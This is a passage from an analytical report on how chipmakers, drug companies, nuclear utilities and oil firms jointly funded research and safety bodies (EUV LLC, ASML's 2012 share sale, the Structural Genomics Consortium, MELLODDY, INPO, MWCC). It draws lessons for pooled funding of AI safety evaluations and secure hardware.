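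Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judge that the agreement was better designed and managed than earlier ones of its kind, but that it showed how hard it is to balance political and economic goals. The political goal seems not to have been met. Officials wanted to protect American toolmakers from Japanese competition, but ended up with no American toolmaker and less competition. AI developers that used government laboratories for secure testing might face similar restrictions on which foreign companies could take part, even if the developers paid the full cost.

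EUV LLC closed in 2004, after building a prototype that showed EUV light could print fine circuits. VerWey reports that observers generally regard the consortium as a success, and it answered many of the scientific questions. Its members had originally hoped to have a machine ready for factories by 2004, but the consortium did not get one into production, which needed far more money.

### ASML sells shares to its customers

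EUV then fell further behind, partly because toolmakers kept finding ways to print finer lines with the older lasers. Canon had stopped developing EUV by 2009, and Nikon stopped in 2011. Intel had bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep it working on EUV. That left only ASML, whose EUV machines were too slow and broke down too often for commercial use.

In July 2012, ASML offered its largest customers up to 25 percent of its shares if they also helped pay for its research (ASML, 2012). Intel signed first. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, and Samsung followed within two months. The table shows the terms ASML announced and two calculated figures. Intel's payment for shares is the number of shares it received multiplied by the price per share, and TSMC's research commitment is the total minus Intel's and Samsung's commitments.

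| Investor | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Committed to research over five years | Research money as a share of the price paid for shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51 billion | €829 million | 33% |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | about €275 million | 33% |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million | 55% |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion | 36% |

Intel, Samsung and TSMC all paid €39.91 a share, the average market price over the 20 trading days before the announcement, so none of them got a discount. Samsung contributed about as much research money as TSMC but took a smaller stake. Intel's research commitment was three times as large as either of theirs because it included €553 million for machines to handle 450-millimetre wafers, which would have held about twice as many chips as the standard 300-millimetre ones. The other €276 million was for EUV. Intel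 hoped the money would bring both technologies forward by as much as two years.

Intel recorded part of its research funding for ASML as prepayment for machines it would receive later, according to CDRinfo's *Intel Invests In ASML To Accelerate Next-Generation Semiconductor Manufacturing Technologies*. It also promised to order EUV and 450-millimetre machines in advance, which assured ASML of at least one buyer.

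ASML passed all of the €3.85 billion it received for the shares on to its other shareholders. Under the plan it set out in September 2012, a shareholder would receive €918 in cash for every 100 shares and be left with 77. The effect was the same as if the three chipmakers had bought 23 of every 100 shares from the existing owners, and the total number of shares did not change.

Histories of the programme tend to blur the difference between the customers' share purchases and their research funding. VerWey writes that Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, to fund EUV in exchange for equity. But only about a quarter of Intel's money was for research, and some of that was for 450-millimetre wafers. Hacker describes the share sale as partly a desperate attempt to keep ASML's research going, and says the funding helped ASML buy Cymer, its light-source supplier, for $2.5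 billion. The money from the shares cannot have paid directly for the research or for Cymer, since ASML gave that money away. The research commitments came to €276 million a year (about $340 million at the time). By 2015 ASML was spending more than $1 billion a year on research, so its customers were covering at most about a third.

The investors got very little control. ASML issued the shares to Dutch foundations, which gave each chipmaker receipts that carried no votes except in extraordinary circumstances. Samsung and TSMC therefore did not have to worry that Intel, with three times TSMC's stake, would use its votes to get machines first. The investors could not sell for a time, and none could raise its holding above 19.9 percent for six years. Any chipmaker could buy the machines, even one that had not invested, and ASML's chief executive promised that the results would be available to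 all "with no restrictions". The American antitrust waiting period ended without regulators asking ASML or Intel for more information.

### Why pay for a machine that everyone can buy

Funding research through a shared supplier lets rivals support the same work without revealing their secrets to one another. Intel, Samsung and TSMC each signed with ASML, and each could tell ASML's engineers what was going wrong in its own factory. ASML used what it learned to improve a machine it sold to all three. Some knowledge still leaks, since a fix that one chipmaker helped find soon reaches the others. But a chipmaker's designs and most of its manufacturing process stay private, so the rivals need to trust only the supplier.

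But selling to everyone invites free-riding. In the earlier example of four firms and a project that costs 100, a firm that pays its quarter gains 15, while one that lets the other three pay gains 40. If the four firms also buy a combined 25 percent of the supplier at a fair price, each owns 6.25 percent. The project would then have to raise the supplier's value by 400, four times the project's cost, for each firm's shares to return the 25 it spent on research.

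The figures were much more favourable for ASML's investors. At €39.91 a share, ASML was worth about €17 billion. If its value rose by €6 billion, or 36 percent, the gain on a 23 percent stake would cover the entire €1.38 billion of research money. Hacker now puts ASML's value at more than $400 billion, nearly 20 times what it was in 2012. The chipmakers would have had no share of this gain if they had given a grant to a laboratory, even if it had led to better machines.

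But the stake did not remove the incentive to free-ride, because a chipmaker could have bought ASML shares on the stock exchange, left others to fund the research, and gained from the same rise in the share price. The stake did give each investor back part of the value that its own money created for ASML, or 15 cents of each euro for Intel. That return matters most to a firm that thinks the project might stall without its funding.

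Intel was probably in that position. It committed before TSMC or Samsung did, and it promised the €553 million for 450-millimetre machines even if ASML's shareholders rejected the rest of the plan. It had also gone first in 1997. The four equal firms in the example get stuck because each waits for the others, but a single large buyer with a lot to lose can end the wait by paying early. A shared AI safety project might likewise depend on one or two of the largest developers going first and accepting that smaller rivals might pay proportionally less or nothing.

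Equity financing also works only if the supplier can expect large profits. A maker of secure hardware might expect them if it sold to many industries, but a jointly financed AI evaluator probably could not.

### Late machines and a single supplier

Chipmakers lost interest in 450-millimetre wafers, and ASML paused its work on them in 2013, little more than a year after Intel had committed two-thirds of its funding for ASML's research to them. ASML shipped its first EUV production system the same year, but Samsung and TSMC did not ship products made with EUV until 2019. ASML says high-volume manufacturing with EUV began at the start of 2020. In 2012 it had forecast EUV for the second half of the decade, so it only just met that forecast. Nobody can say whether the machine would have taken longer without the customers' money.

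TSMC's engineers may have mattered as much as its money. Hacker describes how they worked with ASML's engineers until a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month, and how pressure from Apple, by then TSMC's largest customer, made the work urgent. The two teams redesigned the equipment that produced the tin droplets, so the mirrors stayed cleaner and the machine ran for longer. Intel had contributed three times as much research money as TSMC but did not begin volume production with EUV until 2023. Funding the machine gave Intel no lead over other customers, since they could all buy it.

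Intel at least owned shares that had risen in value. All three investors eventually sold their stakes. TSMC sold as early as 2015, before most of the rise. The sales did not affect the supply of machines, because the right to buy them had never depended on owning shares.

The industry now depends completely on ASML, which has 100 percent of the market for EUV machines and about 83 percent of all lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In 2001 ASML and Nikon were quoting $15 million to $20 million for a future EUV machine. The first one that ASML shipped to a customer's research site, in 2010, cost $120 million, and by 2023 the reported price was $350 million. Much of that increase reflects better and more complicated machines, but buyers also have no other supplier. TechSpot reported in 2026 that they cannot even move a machine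 without ASML's involvement. Dependence on one company also gives governments a simple way to control who can buy the machines, and the Netherlands blocks EUV sales to China.

Nikon had already left before the 2012 programme, so the programme did not create this monopoly. It made ASML's lead harder to challenge, but the earlier decisions probably did more to limit competition, especially the exclusion of Japanese toolmakers from EUV LLC and the sale of Silicon Valley Group. Nikon also hurt itself by betting on electron beams and, in Hacker's account, by trying to solve too many problems without outside partners. A challenger would now have to match ASML's decades of experience. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed up to $150 million for xLight, a company developing a different light source, but the new source would replace only one part of the machine.

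The profits that made ASML's shares valuable came largely from selling machines to the same chipmakers that had funded it. The chipmakers could accept this while they owned part of the company, but they have kept paying its prices since selling their shares. AI developers that funded a common supplier of secure hardware would have the most bargaining power before they paid. They could then demand a limit on prices, or the right to license the design to a second manufacturer if the first raised prices or failed to deliver. EUV LLC planned to license several toolmakers on equal terms, but it started the research before finding out which ones the government would allow.

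## Research consortia among drug companies

Chipmakers could share the cost of a better machine because they competed on the chips they made with it. Drug companies compete largely on knowledge, such as which proteins drive a disease and which molecules act on them, so a company that shares too much may lose a potential medicine to a rival. They have still funded joint research in several different ways since the late 1990s. Each time, they had to agree on what was precompetitive, and the answer depended on what they sold and what they could still keep secret.

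### Publishing genetic markers so that nobody could own them

A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a point in human DNA where the chemical "letter" differs from one person to another. Biologists use SNPs as markers. If people with a disease have one version of a SNP more often than healthy people do, a nearby gene may contribute to the disease. In the late 1990s researchers expected SNPs to lead to new tests and treatments, and several companies set out to patent them. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a French biotechnology company, to build two private databases of SNPs.

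*The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes a similar threat that the large drug companies had faced a few years earlier. By early 1994, two startups, Human Genome Sciences and Incyte, had filed for patents on nearly 50,000 gene fragments. Drug companies feared that they would have to negotiate with many patent owners before selling a single product. SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to Human Genome Sciences' collection. Merck instead gave university researchers and others an initial $10 million to find the same kind of fragments and publish them, so that nobody else could claim them.

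The SNP Consortium, founded in 1999, applied Merck's approach to SNPs. Thirteen drug and information technology companies joined public and charitable funders. According to *Openness as infrastructure*, together they contributed more than $50 million, most of it from the companies. They hoped to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. By the end of 2001 they had released 1.4 million, and the final total was 1.8 million, at roughly $28 each. By 2005, Sturdy reports, even the most confident commercial competitors had accepted that they might as well release their own SNPs.

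The consortium did nothing to discourage free-riding, since anyone could use the results, including companies that had paid nothing. But joining was cheap. If the thirteen companies had split $50 million equally, each would have paid about $4 million, while SmithKline Beecham alone had spent $125 million on access to one firm's gene fragments. A company may tolerate free-riders when its own share is small and the alternative is to pay another firm far more.

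Sturdy argues that the drug companies acted defensively, to stop biotechnology firms from gaining power over them. Alan Williamson, the Merck executive who designed the company's publishing project and helped to start the consortium, described research tools as generally "pre-competitive" for drug companies. That was true for Merck, which sold medicines, but not for Incyte, which sold the tools. AI developers might likewise regard a free set of evaluations as pre-competitive, while an independent company that sells evaluations would see it as a subsidised competitor.

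### Nominating proteins in confidence

Williamson later helped write the business plan for the Structural Genomics Consortium. Most medicines work by attaching to a protein, and chemists can design them more easily if they know the protein's three-dimensional shape. Finding one shape could cost as much as a million dollars, according to the consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*. Drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, began planning a joint effort in 2000, and the consortium opened in 2003. It pays scientists in university laboratories, now in six countries, to determine protein structures. They also develop chemical probes, small molecules that act on one protein so that researchers can find out what it does.

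A company that asks for the structure of a particular protein reveals which diseases it may be working on. The consortium therefore keeps the requests secret from other members. CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University, interviewed the consortium's managers, scientists and members about how this works:

1. A company joins by paying a fee. In the phase from 2020 to 2025, €5 million bought the right to nominate proteins, a say in choosing the board and scientific committees, and places for the company's own scientists in the laboratories.
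2. The board, on which every member has a representative, sets goals for five years and reviews them annually.
3. Each company tells the consortium's management which proteins or probes interest it. Management does not disclose these proposals to the other companies.
4. Management selects the targets and assigns companies to projects, following their proposals as far as possible. It allows no more than two companies to work on the same probe.
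5. Members know what all the projects are, but not which company is working on which. A project manager meets each company privately every six to eight weeks, and reports to joint meetings only in aggregate.
6. Scientific committees and outside experts check the results. Members can use them for up to 24 months before the consortium publishes them for anyone to use.

Nobody, including members, may patent the structures, probes or antibodies that the consortium produces. A company can still patent a medicine it later designs using them. CSTEPS found that this rule worked partly because members could not negotiate exceptions. Several companies had helped plan the consortium, but it began with a single partner, so it could settle the rule before others could object.

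Sources appear to conflict on the head start. CSTEPS reports that the board extended it from 12 months to 24, while the consortium promises in its FAQ to release results "immediately". The two accounts may describe different products or different years. Even without a delay, members have the advantage of choosing the proteins. Non-members can use every published structure, but they depend on someone else choosing the protein they need.

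SEMATECH scaled its dues to sales, whereas the Structural Genomics Consortium charges a high fee that keeps small companies out. Some proposed other ways of taking part, but the consortium refused because it wanted to treat all members equally. AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Merck & Co, Pfizer and Takeda were its nine company members in the 2020 to 2025 phase. If each paid €5 million, they provided €45 million in total. Governments and charities added more. Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery* reports that members committed nearly $50 million for four years in an earlier round, and that four companies also offered more than $9 million of help in kind, mainly chemistry.

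The consortium has produced what it was set up to produce. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* counts 1,195 protein structures by 2013. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) now counts more than 4,000, along with more than 200 probes developed with partners and more than 140 donated by companies and universities. It is harder to tell how many medicines resulted. Everyone CSTEPS interviewed thought the consortium effective, but they all ran it, worked for it or belonged to it.

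### Public cash and company staff

The Innovative Medicines Initiative relied much more on in-kind contributions. The European Union and EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, launched it in 2008 with a budget of €2 billion. Half came from the EU in cash, and most of the rest came from companies as researchers' time, materials and equipment, according to *The Innovative Medicines Initiative*. Drug companies received none of the EU money, which went to universities, small firms, patient groups and regulators. For the second phase, which began in 2014, EFPIA's *EU-Industry Contribution to IMI2* (2016) lists €1,638 million from the EU, €1,425 million from EFPIA's side and €213 million from other sectors.

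The initiative eventually funded more than 159 projects. At one stage, Sanofi, GSK, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca were the most active companies, each with 44 to 51 teams, according to *Open innovation and external sources of innovation*. In the eTRANSAFE project, companies pooled more than 10,000 drug safety studies. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes how they then explored sharing raw toxicity data, because a model trained on several companies' compounds can make reliable predictions about more kinds of molecule.

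Staff time is hard to value when a company contributes it to match public cash. Suppose the EU gives a project €2 million and a company matches it with ten researchers, whose time it values at €200,000 each. If five of them would have done the same work anyway, the company has added only €1 million, and the public has paid for two-thirds of the additional research. An auditor can check the salaries, but not what the researchers would otherwise have been doing. The developers' compute credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab are similarly hard to value.

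The successor programme, the Innovative Health Initiative, argues in *IHI In Focus 2024* that its results would be "significantly thinner and less impressive" if companies had given only cash, with no contributions in kind. That is plausible, since company staff, like SEMATECH's borrowed engineers, bring experience that is hard to buy. But the programme depends on companies' support, so it is not neutral. Even if the staff are useful, they may not be worth the amount the companies claim.

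Companies also had the first say over what the initiative studied. They identified a need and defined a project's scope, and academic groups then competed to join. This gave companies a reason to take part, but it meant that the agenda came largely from industry even though half the money was public. It would have been hard to find a sponsor for a problem that mattered to patients but interested no company. In a talk summarised in *Opportunities and Challenges for Drug Development*, Matthias Gottwald of Bayer presented the initiative as a way for companies, academics and others to tackle problems that none of them could or would tackle alone. That is a good reason to work together, but it does not explain why industry should choose the problems.

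The risk would be greater in AI safety, because AI developers have reason to prefer lenient tests, whereas a drug company that helps choose a research topic usually wants an answer. A fund that mixed public and private money would therefore need somebody other than the developers to choose at least some of the tests.

### Shared forms for clinical trials

TransCelerate is a consortium of drug companies that share procedures for testing medicines in people. Every clinical trial starts with a written plan, the protocol, and ends with a long report that the company sends to regulators. An international guideline has described what the report should contain since 1995. Many companies treat it as a strict template, though regulators did not intend it as one. *Optimizing Clinical Study Report Development Through Lean Authoring* describes how TransCelerate developed a shared interpretation of the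 guidelines in 2015. The consortium now offers templates for protocols, statistical plans and reports.

Companies can share these templates easily because the layout of a trial report doesn't affect which medicine doctors choose. TransCelerate also lets outsiders use them. EU-PEARL, a European project on trials that test several treatments under one plan, adapted two of the templates, as *Developing generic templates to shape the future* explains.

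Sharing data from past trials takes more care. In one project, TransCelerate wanted to know how many errors or missing results companies tolerate before they investigate a trial. *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials* describes the procedure. Companies that volunteered filled in a form for each trial, giving its size, phase and medical field but no name. An independent consultant collected the forms and balanced the combined data so that no single company's trials dominated. Members could then see what was normal in the industry without finding out which companies were unusual.

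A standard an industry writes for itself may require too little. *Critical review of the TransCelerate Template for clinical study reports* found that the template's instructions were not detailed enough for adequate reporting of side effects and laboratory results. It also noted that TransCelerate had not declared any input from regulators. The review promotes a competing guide, CORE Reference, so it is not impartial, but its complaint about regulators does not depend on which guide is better. A reporting format for AI evaluations could also require too little if developers wrote it alone.

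### Training a model on ten private libraries

MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, used data that companies guard much more closely. Drug companies test molecules in assays, laboratory experiments that measure whether a molecule affects a protein or is likely to be toxic. A machine-learning model trained on the results can predict how an untested molecule will behave, usually more accurately with more data. But companies treat most of these results as trade secrets because the molecules aren't yet patented.

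The ten participating companies were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. The project received €18 million from the EU and the industry side of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The companies used federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) explain in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that all ten companies trained a common part of the model. Each company also had a private part that never left its control and that turned the common part's output into predictions for the company's own assays.

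The changes to a model can reveal the data behind them. With access to one company's changes, an attacker could tell with more than 90 percent accuracy whether that company had used a particular molecule. The companies therefore disguised their changes with random numbers that cancelled out in the total. Suppose three companies want to add up the changes 2, 5 and −1:

| Company | True change | Number shared with the first company | Number shared with the second company | Number shared with the third company | What it sends |
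|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | none | +7 | −3 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | −7 | none | +4 | 2 |
| Third | −1 | +3 | −4 | none | −2 |
| Total | 6 | | | | 6 |

The server adds up the figures and gets the right total without receiving any of the true changes. MELLODDY's companies also added a secret number that they shared with each other but not with the server, which hid the total from the server too.

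A participant could still discover that one of the ten companies had used a certain molecule, but not which one. That protection would fail if a company left halfway through, because the others could compare the totals before and after. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. An outside firm audited the system, each company's own security experts examined it, and at least three companies had to review every later change to the code. Computing was a modest expense, at about $1.2 million in the third year.

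Joint training improved all ten companies' models, but not by much. Oldenhof and colleagues found that it typically closed 4 percent of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when the model sorted molecules into active and inactive, and 2 percent when it estimated the strength of an effect. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own sorting models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model that scored 0.7 alone would therefore have reached about 0.712 after joint training.

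Joint training also allowed the models to make confident predictions about more kinds of molecule. Oldenhof and colleagues report a 10 percent increase, and the later review gives 12 percent. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), adds that more data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less. The gains were markedly larger for safety tests and for assays of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. This is encouraging for precompetitive work, because every company faces those problems whatever disease it is trying to treat.

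The benefits were also uneven, and companies that contributed little data gained more. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen (2026) in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. Paying each company for what it added could help, but the masking that protected the data also hid the contributions. The standard fair measure of contribution, the Shapley value, averages how much a participant adds to every possible group of the others. With ten companies, that could mean training and comparing models for 1,023 different groups. Free-riding would also be hard to detect in a joint AI project that hid each developer's data in this way.

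### Private data or new public data

MELLODDY planned to offer its technology to the rest of the industry for a fee, according to CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*. Amsen describes several other arrangements that companies have tried since then, including TuneLab, which Eli Lilly launched in 2025. TuneLab gives other firms access to some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had accepted only about 50 by April 2026, after interviewing candidates about the quality of their science. Selecting partners may reduce the unfairness that Buchanan complained of, but it puts one competitor in charge of the shared tool.

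Five companies are testing federated learning for antibodies and similar medicines in a pilot called FAITE. Another group, the AI Structural Biology Network, plans to use its members' private data to improve OpenFold3, a public model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. The network's members will keep their data secret, but everybody, including companies that contribute nothing, will get the improved model.

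Other companies have begun to pay for new data that can be made public. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium lead Ligand-AI, in which companies, universities and hospitals measure how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and publish the results. OpenBind, led by the Diamond Light Source research facility in Britain, hopes that it and other facilities will eventually publish half a million structures of proteins bound to small molecules. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that producing public data together might be better than "more complex federated learning". Existing company data mostly cover familiar molecules, so combining them adds less variety than one might expect from the amount of data.

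Outside laboratories can also send the Structural Genomics Consortium a purified protein and receive a list of molecules that attach to it, provided that they let the consortium share the screening data. This resembles the confidential nominations, except that the laboratory provides a protein instead of paying a fee. AI developers could similarly submit a suspected weakness, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards, and receive a well-designed test for it that everyone could use.

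### Do AI developers have the same reasons to share?

Drug companies could give up patents on SNPs and protein structures because they expected to patent the medicines. A rival that reads the same structure still has to find its own molecule, test it in people and avoid existing patents. AI developers have no equally strong protection for a finished model, and depend mainly on keeping its weights secret and moving faster than their rivals. Developers that keep their weights secret can still share many evaluations, because rivals can't learn how to build a model from a published test of whether it helps people make weapons. Sharing interpretability tools is riskier, because they may help a rival improve its product. A two-year head start like the Structural Genomics Consortium's would also be far too long in AI, where developers replace their models within months.

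Regulators give drug companies another reason to cooperate. A company cannot sell a medicine without approval, so it benefits from a trial format or safety test that regulators already accept, and it loses little when its rivals benefit too. Regulators also took part in the Innovative Medicines Initiative, and the Innovative Health Initiative reports that regulators have endorsed some project results. In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it, so a shared evaluation may reassure customers but does not help the developer get permission to sell. If a law did require evaluations, developers would have much more reason to pay for a common set, and the government would be better able to reject a weak one.

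Drug companies also lose money by repeating one another's failures. About 90 percent of the drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail, according to Oldenhof and colleagues. If four companies each spend $50 million testing a drug against a protein that turns out to have no role in the disease, they waste $200 million. A joint study that exposed the mistake for $20 million would save them $180 million. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way* similarly argues that the Structural Genomics Consortium, by working openly, reduces duplication and spreads risks that no single institution could bear.

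AI developers can also repeat each other's mistakes. If a method for monitoring AI agents fails at one company, it may well fail at the others, and each could spend months finding out. But a drug company pays for its own failed trial, whereas much of the harm from a failed safety method could fall on the public. A failed evaluation may also embarrass the developer whose model failed it, which is not a risk when drug companies share the structure of a protein. Developers would probably find it easier to pool research on why a method fails than to share the scores of particular models.

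The timing of the agreement to publish also matters. Once a company knows that a line of research is hopeless, it can gain by keeping quiet while its rivals waste money on it. Before anyone knows, each company is equally likely to be the one wasting money. Members of the Structural Genomics Consortium agree, before its scientists start work, that the results will be published. AI developers would also have to agree in advance, because a developer that had already discovered a flaw in everyone's safeguards might prefer to fix its own and say nothing.

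## Joint safety bodies in nuclear power and offshore oil

Drug companies pooled research mainly to save money and find better medicines. Nuclear utilities and oil companies have paid for joint bodies whose only purpose is safety, but only after accidents in their industries. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Four oil companies announced the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) in July 2010, three months after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. INPO inspects plants to prevent accidents, while MWCC keeps equipment ready to stop a leak that has already begun.

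### One accident threatens every owner

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter government rules. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened two months later. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study based on more than a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees argues that the industry responded this way because the owner of a well-run plant could not protect itself from the effects of an accident at a badly run one. Such an accident would turn the public and the government against nuclear power as a whole. INPO gives much the same reason for its members' support in its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

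Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of 26 utilities $2 billion. A safety programme costing $99 million a year, INPO's budget in 2010, would pay for itself across the industry if it cut the yearly chance of an accident by about 0.2 percentage points. For one utility paying alone, it would have to cut the chance by about 5 points. The shared danger makes the programme worth funding jointly, but each utility would still prefer the others to pay, so INPO also needed ways to keep its members from leaving.

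Utilities risked less by helping one another than chipmakers or drug companies did, because most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices and did not compete for customers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* adds that collective action raises stronger antitrust concerns for oil executives than for regulated utilities. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, INPO's members continued to share safety lessons, although they keep power-market data private. INPO was nearly 20 years old by then, so its survival does not show that direct competitors would have founded it.

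### Inspections, grades and insurance

Each utility pays INPO dues based on the number of sites and reactors it owns. In 2010 the budget was just under $1 million per reactor, or about $3.8 million for the average utility. The total budget has since grown only to about $110 million, a decrease after inflation. Members also lend staff for 18 to 24 months, as SEMATECH's members did, and INPO expected them to provide another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. INPO pays its permanent employees salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect.

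The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how an INPO inspection worked in 2011. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to aim for mere compliance. Since 2021, it has alternated full reviews with shorter visits and matched the size of the visiting team to the plant's record.

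INPO began grading plants after a 1983 workshop for chief executives, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). At its annual conference, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and the rest a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5, which INPO last gave in the late 1980s, leads to a shutdown. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

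INPO does not make the grades public, arguing that plant workers would not speak frankly to inspectors if outsiders could use the reports against them. It also removes the plant's name before circulating lessons to other utilities. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether so many plants deserve the top two grades or whether inspectors are grading their colleagues leniently.

One outsider, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), does see the evaluations. NEIL is the utilities' own mutual insurer and covers plant damage, decontamination and interruptions to power supply. It charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It requires policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission reported that no utility had ever tried the second option. If one did, NEIL's board would probably discuss cancelling its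 cover, so a utility that left INPO to save a few million dollars in dues could lose its reactor insurance.

NEIL insures the owner's losses, while the Price-Anderson Act covers harm to the public. The Act limits what owners have to pay, but it also makes them share large claims through a charge on every reactor, so one owner's accident can directly cost all of them money. Insurance for the plant still helps protect the neighbours, because an accident that releases much radiation will usually have wrecked the reactor first.

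INPO also needs the regulator's backing. The NRC checks that plants obey federal rules, while INPO grades them against higher standards that it has no legal power to enforce. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the utility's response did not satisfy it. The NRC then ordered the plant to close. When the utility submitted a plan for reopening, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had not been enough to fix the plant while it was running, but INPO's opinion carried much more weight once the utility needed permission to reopen.

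### Safer plants without a comparison group

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically six times a year and produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have. An automatic shutdown means a safety system is working as intended, but a plant that has six a year clearly has recurring faults. By 2007, INPO reported, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and median output was above 91 percent of capacity. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

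It is much harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every company licensed to run a reactor in the United States has belonged to it from the beginning, so economists cannot compare members with non-members, as they did for SEMATECH. The government also added regulations and strengthened enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links safer plants to the end of the favourable political and regulatory treatment the industry had received since 1954.

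Competition may have helped too. In a newsletter from the industry's main lobby group (NEI 2000), the group's president called competition the best thing to happen to nuclear power in a long time, and noted that nuclear plants had done well in the 24 states that had restructured their electricity markets. A plant that sells at market prices loses money whenever it stops, so its owner has a commercial reason to prevent faults. INPO probably made a real contribution by spreading lessons between plants and confronting bad managers, but the figures do not show its effect separately from those of the other factors.

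The system has also had failures. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have serious damage to the lid of its reactor vessel, and INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture. More recently, INPO and its members set out to halve the number of significant equipment and operating problems from the 2021 level, a goal the NRC's report describes as "challenging". Automatic shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows.

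### Equipment for the next blowout

The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked for 87 days before the company stopped it with a capping stack, a heavy set of valves that a ship lowers onto a well to close it. Few of these existed at the time.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, oil companies pooled money to create the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which cleans up oil at sea. A 1990 federal law required owners of tankers and oil facilities to prove that they had clean-up resources available, which they could do by naming an approved organisation in their plans. The corporation started with $30 million to $35 million for five years of research, then closed its research programme, saying it had achieved the programme's objectives. The oil spill commission's staff paper *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon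 Oil Spill* reports that members kept paying $70 million to $75 million in most years, but that the value of the corporation's equipment fell from about $325 million in 1990 to $113 million in 2008. Some of that decline would be ordinary depreciation, and the corporation spent $25 million on updates in the early 2000s, but much of its equipment was still inadequate for a spill as large as BP's. The legal requirement kept members paying dues but gave them no reason to fund better equipment.

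ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips founded the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) to contain leaking offshore wells. Its chief executive told the House Natural Resources Committee in 2011 that BP and five other companies had since joined. The ten members have equal shares and equal votes. MWCC puts the total investment in its system at over $1 billion, which would be about $100 million per member if they split it equally.

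MWCC keeps its capping stacks on shore near the Gulf and uses them for nothing else. If a damaged well cannot safely be closed, other equipment carries the oil to ships on the surface. The system can handle up to 100,000 barrels a day in water up to 10,000 feet deep, according to ExxonMobil's *The energy industry's joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)*. BP's well released an average of roughly 56,000 barrels a day, or about 4.9 million in total. Nonmembers can pay for access one well at a time. Members and nonmembers alike may have to hire a separate ship to carry the capping stack to the well.

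The Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, suspended some of it after the explosion. It lifted the suspension in October 2010 and announced in November that it would check whether operators had access to adequate containment equipment. It issued the first permit under the new guidance at the end of February 2011, the same month MWCC had its first system ready. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2012) found that every operator that was covered by the November notice and had since received permission to drill had signed up with MWCC, its competitor HWCG, or both. By August 2013 the government had approved 119 permits that cited MWCC's system, according to Offshore Engineer's *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack*.

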